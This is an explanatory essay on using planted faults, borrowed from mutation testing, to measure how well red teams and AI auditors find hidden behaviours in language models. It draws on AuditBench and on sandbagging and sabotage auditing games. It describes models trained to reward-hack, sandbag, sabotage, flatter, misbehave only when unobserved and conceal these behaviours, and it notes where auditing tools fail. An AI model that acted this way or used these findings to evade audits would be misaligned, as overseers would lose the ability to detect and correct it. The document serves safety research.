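### Mutants aimed at the gaps

A mutation tool that follows fixed rules produces many mutants that any reasonable test would catch. Kiele and colleagues instead showed a language model the existing tests and asked for a subtle fault that would pass all of them. They used 542 programming problems from two benchmarks. Each problem had a few basic tests, which the model could see, and a much larger hidden set. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed every basic test and failed at least one hidden test.

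| Source of mutants | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the basic tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown them | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Much of this advantage came from information about the tests, which a model can also get by trial and error. When the researchers told Gemini why its mutants had failed and allowed up to three attempts, it reached 83.5% on HumanEval without seeing the tests in advance, compared with 98.2% when it saw them. GPT-4.1 Mini, a weaker model, reached only 31.7% in its single attempt, even when it saw the tests.

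Another 65 of Gemini's mutants passed both sets of tests. One of the researchers checked them by hand and found that 9 were equivalent, 7 depended on an ambiguous task description, and 49 were real faults that even the larger set had missed. Testers who assumed that every undetected mutant was equivalent would have discarded most of the useful ones.

These percentages aren't mutation scores, because only mutants that pass the basic tests are counted, so the basic tests would score zero on them however good they were. Such mutants are used to find gaps in the tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a system at Meta that does this. One agent plants faults related to a particular concern, another discards mutants that behave the same as the original code, and a third writes tests to catch the rest.

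A red team could ask a similar question about its own tests. If every test of the shop's chatbot puts a false claim of permission in the first message, a language model shown those tests might suggest a fault they would miss, such as a chatbot that accepts these claims only after a long, friendly conversation. The red team could then write a test for that fault before anyone knows whether the real chatbot has it.

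### From programs to models

Tools such as DeepMutation and DeepCrime make mutants of neural networks by methods such as altering the training data or the training process, since nobody can plant a particular fault in a language model by editing one line of code. *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan et al., 2023) explains how testers score inputs on these mutants. An input detects a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original network's, and a good set of inputs reveals many such differences.

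This works for a network that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but it works badly for a chatbot, which may word its answer differently every time without being at fault. Random changes to a chatbot are also unlikely to give it a specific weakness, such as believing anyone who claims to be the manager. Researchers therefore train a model to have a chosen behaviour and see whether other people or programs can find it. This helps red teaming because the total number of planted faults is known and doesn't have to be estimated. If the shop plants 20 faults and its testers find 10, their coverage of the planted faults is 50%.

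### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example by Marks and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its developers score it. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective.

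That is encouraging, but four attempts on one model can't establish a reliable success rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Teams also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

A game needs clean models as well as faulty ones, or a team could win by accusing every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors look for models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately perform badly on tests of their abilities. In a trial round, the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two sandbagging and three unmodified. The unmodified models had no odd behaviour, so false accusations were easier to avoid than in the main game. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the main game, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify the sandbagging models.

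Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so this was an easy version of the task. The sample was also small. An audit with a 37% chance of catching each saboteur would still catch all three about one time in 20, and one that flags half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time.

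### AuditBench as a mutation test

AuditBench, released in February 2026, replaces human teams with an agent that can repeat the game hundreds of times. It contains 14 planted behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on example conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

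An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 audits per set. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The success rate works like a mutation score for auditing methods, averaged over repeated attempts because the agent's behaviour varies.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
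|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Plain chat and summaries from a fixed list of scenarios | 30.9% |
| Plain chat and the best additional tool | 58.0% |

The fixed list came from Petri, a program that expands short written scenarios, called seeds, into long conversations with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 standard seeds and gave the auditor summaries of the 50 most worrying or bizarre conversations. The summaries made the auditor slightly worse overall, but the effect varied widely between behaviours.

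| Planted behaviour | Plain chat | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholding help that might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Total | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 |

The methods do equally well on these two behaviours combined, but each finds something that the other often misses. The scenario list probably helped with the first behaviour because it guaranteed long conversations, which the auditor started less consistently by itself. The standard seeds are mainly about opportunities for serious sabotage, so there was little reason to expect them to reveal a concern for animals.

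But a gap in the list can't fully explain the fall from 60 to 37, because the auditor could still chat with the model. Agents that read the summaries sent only about a third as many test messages as those without them. In half of the audits with summaries, the agent used its messages to check ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. A fixed list can therefore reduce coverage even when testers can still explore freely. Human testers may well react the same way, so a red team should let some of them explore before seeing its list, or without ever seeing it.

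The best tool had another language model write up to 100 varied openings at a time, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the auditor had to write each opening itself, it did no better than with plain chat, and in two-thirds of those audits it never used the tool. Another technique, which altered the audited model's internal state to make it more honest, reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3%. The altered models' output often included confessions to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. A test with planted faults is useful here because it measures the whole process, including whether the auditor uses a tool and interprets the results correctly.

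These rates are generous because the auditor had ten guesses, and a developer might have to investigate nine wrong answers before finding the right one. Every model in the main test also had a planted behaviour, and the auditor knew this, so the test could not measure how often the auditor would raise false alarms.

### When the planted behaviour barely shows

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in their own experiment. They fixed two criteria in advance. On prompts meant to bring out its planted behaviour, a model had to show the behaviour more than 50% of the time, and the researchers had to be confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than the original model. Only seven passed.

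The six that failed include models trained to flatter, promote themselves, favour Russia and agree with users' mistakes. These models were versions of Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the Llama model used for AuditBench's main results. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the 56 Llama models and found that all of them showed their behaviour more than the original model did. That is a lower standard than the one Kane and colleagues set, so some behaviours may be weak in the Llama models too.

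A model that doesn't show its stated behaviour resembles an invalid mutant, because the planting didn't work. If it behaves exactly like the original, it is an equivalent mutant, and no auditor could find a difference. Including such models makes an auditing method look worse than it is. Suppose a red team finds six of 13 planted behaviours, or 46%. If six of the seven it missed aren't present in the models, the team has found six of the seven that are, or 86%.

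Discarding all six on this evidence would be a mistake, though. Flattery could fail the second criterion because the original model already flatters people. Other behaviours may be present but rare, and dropping them from the score would remove the faults that are hardest to find. A chatbot that reveals a customer's address in 5% of suitable conversations has a serious fault, but testers would need 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

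Before the audit begins, the people who planted a behaviour should measure how often it appears in response to prompts that should trigger it. They can then remove the models in which nothing changed and label the rest by how often the behaviour occurs. They should never remove a model because the auditors failed to find anything.

### How far the analogy holds

Mutation testing assumes planted faults are representative of natural ones, an assumption that is harder to defend for language models than for programs. No programmer wrote the model's rules, so there is no reason to expect its faults to be small departures from correct behaviour. It is also unclear whether a red team that can find planted flattery could find, say, a natural tendency to deceive.

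Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, whereas a natural fault may develop gradually throughout training. Their results also depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both types had the same 14 behaviours.

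The best tool depended even more on the planting method. It found about 85% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% for those learned from conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues a document. The tool was partly recovering the training material, which a developer looking for a natural fault couldn't count on.

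A second tool, which has the model write messages from imaginary users, benefited in a similar way. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there, much like those in its training conversations. The auditor then tested how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. Auditors using plain chat rarely found it. A red team that practises on such models may get better at recognising how researchers plant faults without getting better at finding natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the published results include the behaviours in those models.

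Planting a fault in a model can introduce others that nobody intended. Because of a mistake in one set of AuditBench training data, some models learned to finish their answer and then invent the user's next message. The researchers discovered this when they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found invented messages in about 20% of them. The worst affected model invented a message in 66.3% of its replies to a set of test prompts. An auditor who reported this real and obvious fault would have received no credit, because it wasn't the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The rate in the worst affected model fell to 0.6%.

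Some planted faults are too well hidden for prompting to reveal. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the replies. They then tried ten attacks meant to make each model reveal this behaviour. The faulty models seemed to confess to it no more often than clean models did. Without the clean models for comparison, an auditor could easily have taken these apparent confessions as proof that the attacks worked.

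The researchers could tell the models apart by training a small part of each one on examples of the suspected behaviour, because a model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more quickly and more widely. This method requires the ability to train the model and a good idea of what to look for, so it can't replace an open-ended search.

Software researchers compared mutants with real faults, and red teams could likewise compare planted faults with natural faults that they already know about. Kane and colleagues give two examples of natural faults. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Planted faults would be a reasonable substitute for natural ones if the methods that find the most planted faults also find the most natural faults when auditors don't know about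 the natural faults in advance. A useful comparison would need many more than two natural faults.

### A mutation score for a red-team programme

The shop could still get useful information from planted faults if it took these problems into account. It might proceed as follows:

1. Choose faults from its fault model and past incidents, including some that appear only in long conversations or in one language.
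2. Plant each fault in a separate copy of the chatbot, using several training methods.
3. Retrain some copies on harmless material, so that signs of retraining don't give the faulty ones away.
4. Measure how often each fault appears when triggered, and remove copies that behave like the original.
5. Have the red team test every copy with its normal methods and budget, without knowing which ones are faulty.
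6. Have independent reviewers decide whether each reported failure mode matches the planted fault.

The score is then

mutation score = planted faults found / valid planted faults.

Suppose the shop plants 20 faults and removes four copies that show no change. The red team finds 10 of the remaining 16, a score of 63%. It also wrongly reports a planted fault in one of eight clean copies. With so few models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 82%. The shop should also break the score down by planting method.

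| Training method | Valid faults | Found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the fault | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Example conversations | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 63% |

Nobody knows which method better imitates natural faults, so the cautious choice is to plan around the 38%. A low score is easier to interpret than a high one because it shows that the team misses faults known to be present. A high score shows only that the team can find faults like the planted ones.

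The trial round of the sandbagging game allowed eight person-hours per model. At that rate, testing the 24 copies would take 192 hours and cost about $26,700, based on the $139 an hour that experts cost in the prompt injection study. A search program could repeat the exercise for much less. The shop could also give the same copies to a taxonomy-guided team, a crowd and a search program, and compare the share of faults each finds on the same budget.

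Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many natural faults remain undiscovered. Suppose the red team finds 15 natural faults in the same exercise. If it finds natural faults at the same rate as planted ones, those 15 are 63% of the total, so there are about 24 and nine remain undiscovered. If it finds them at half that rate, there are about 48 and 33 remain. This is the capture–recapture method again, with the planted faults as the first sample. The estimate depends almost entirely on how closely the planted faults resemble the natural ones.

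The shop would need new planted faults for each round, because testers who know the old answers will look for them. It should also occasionally change the training methods used to plant them, and keep at least one method the red team has never seen. If the team's score drops sharply on faults planted by the unfamiliar method, the team has probably learned to recognise how the earlier faults were planted.
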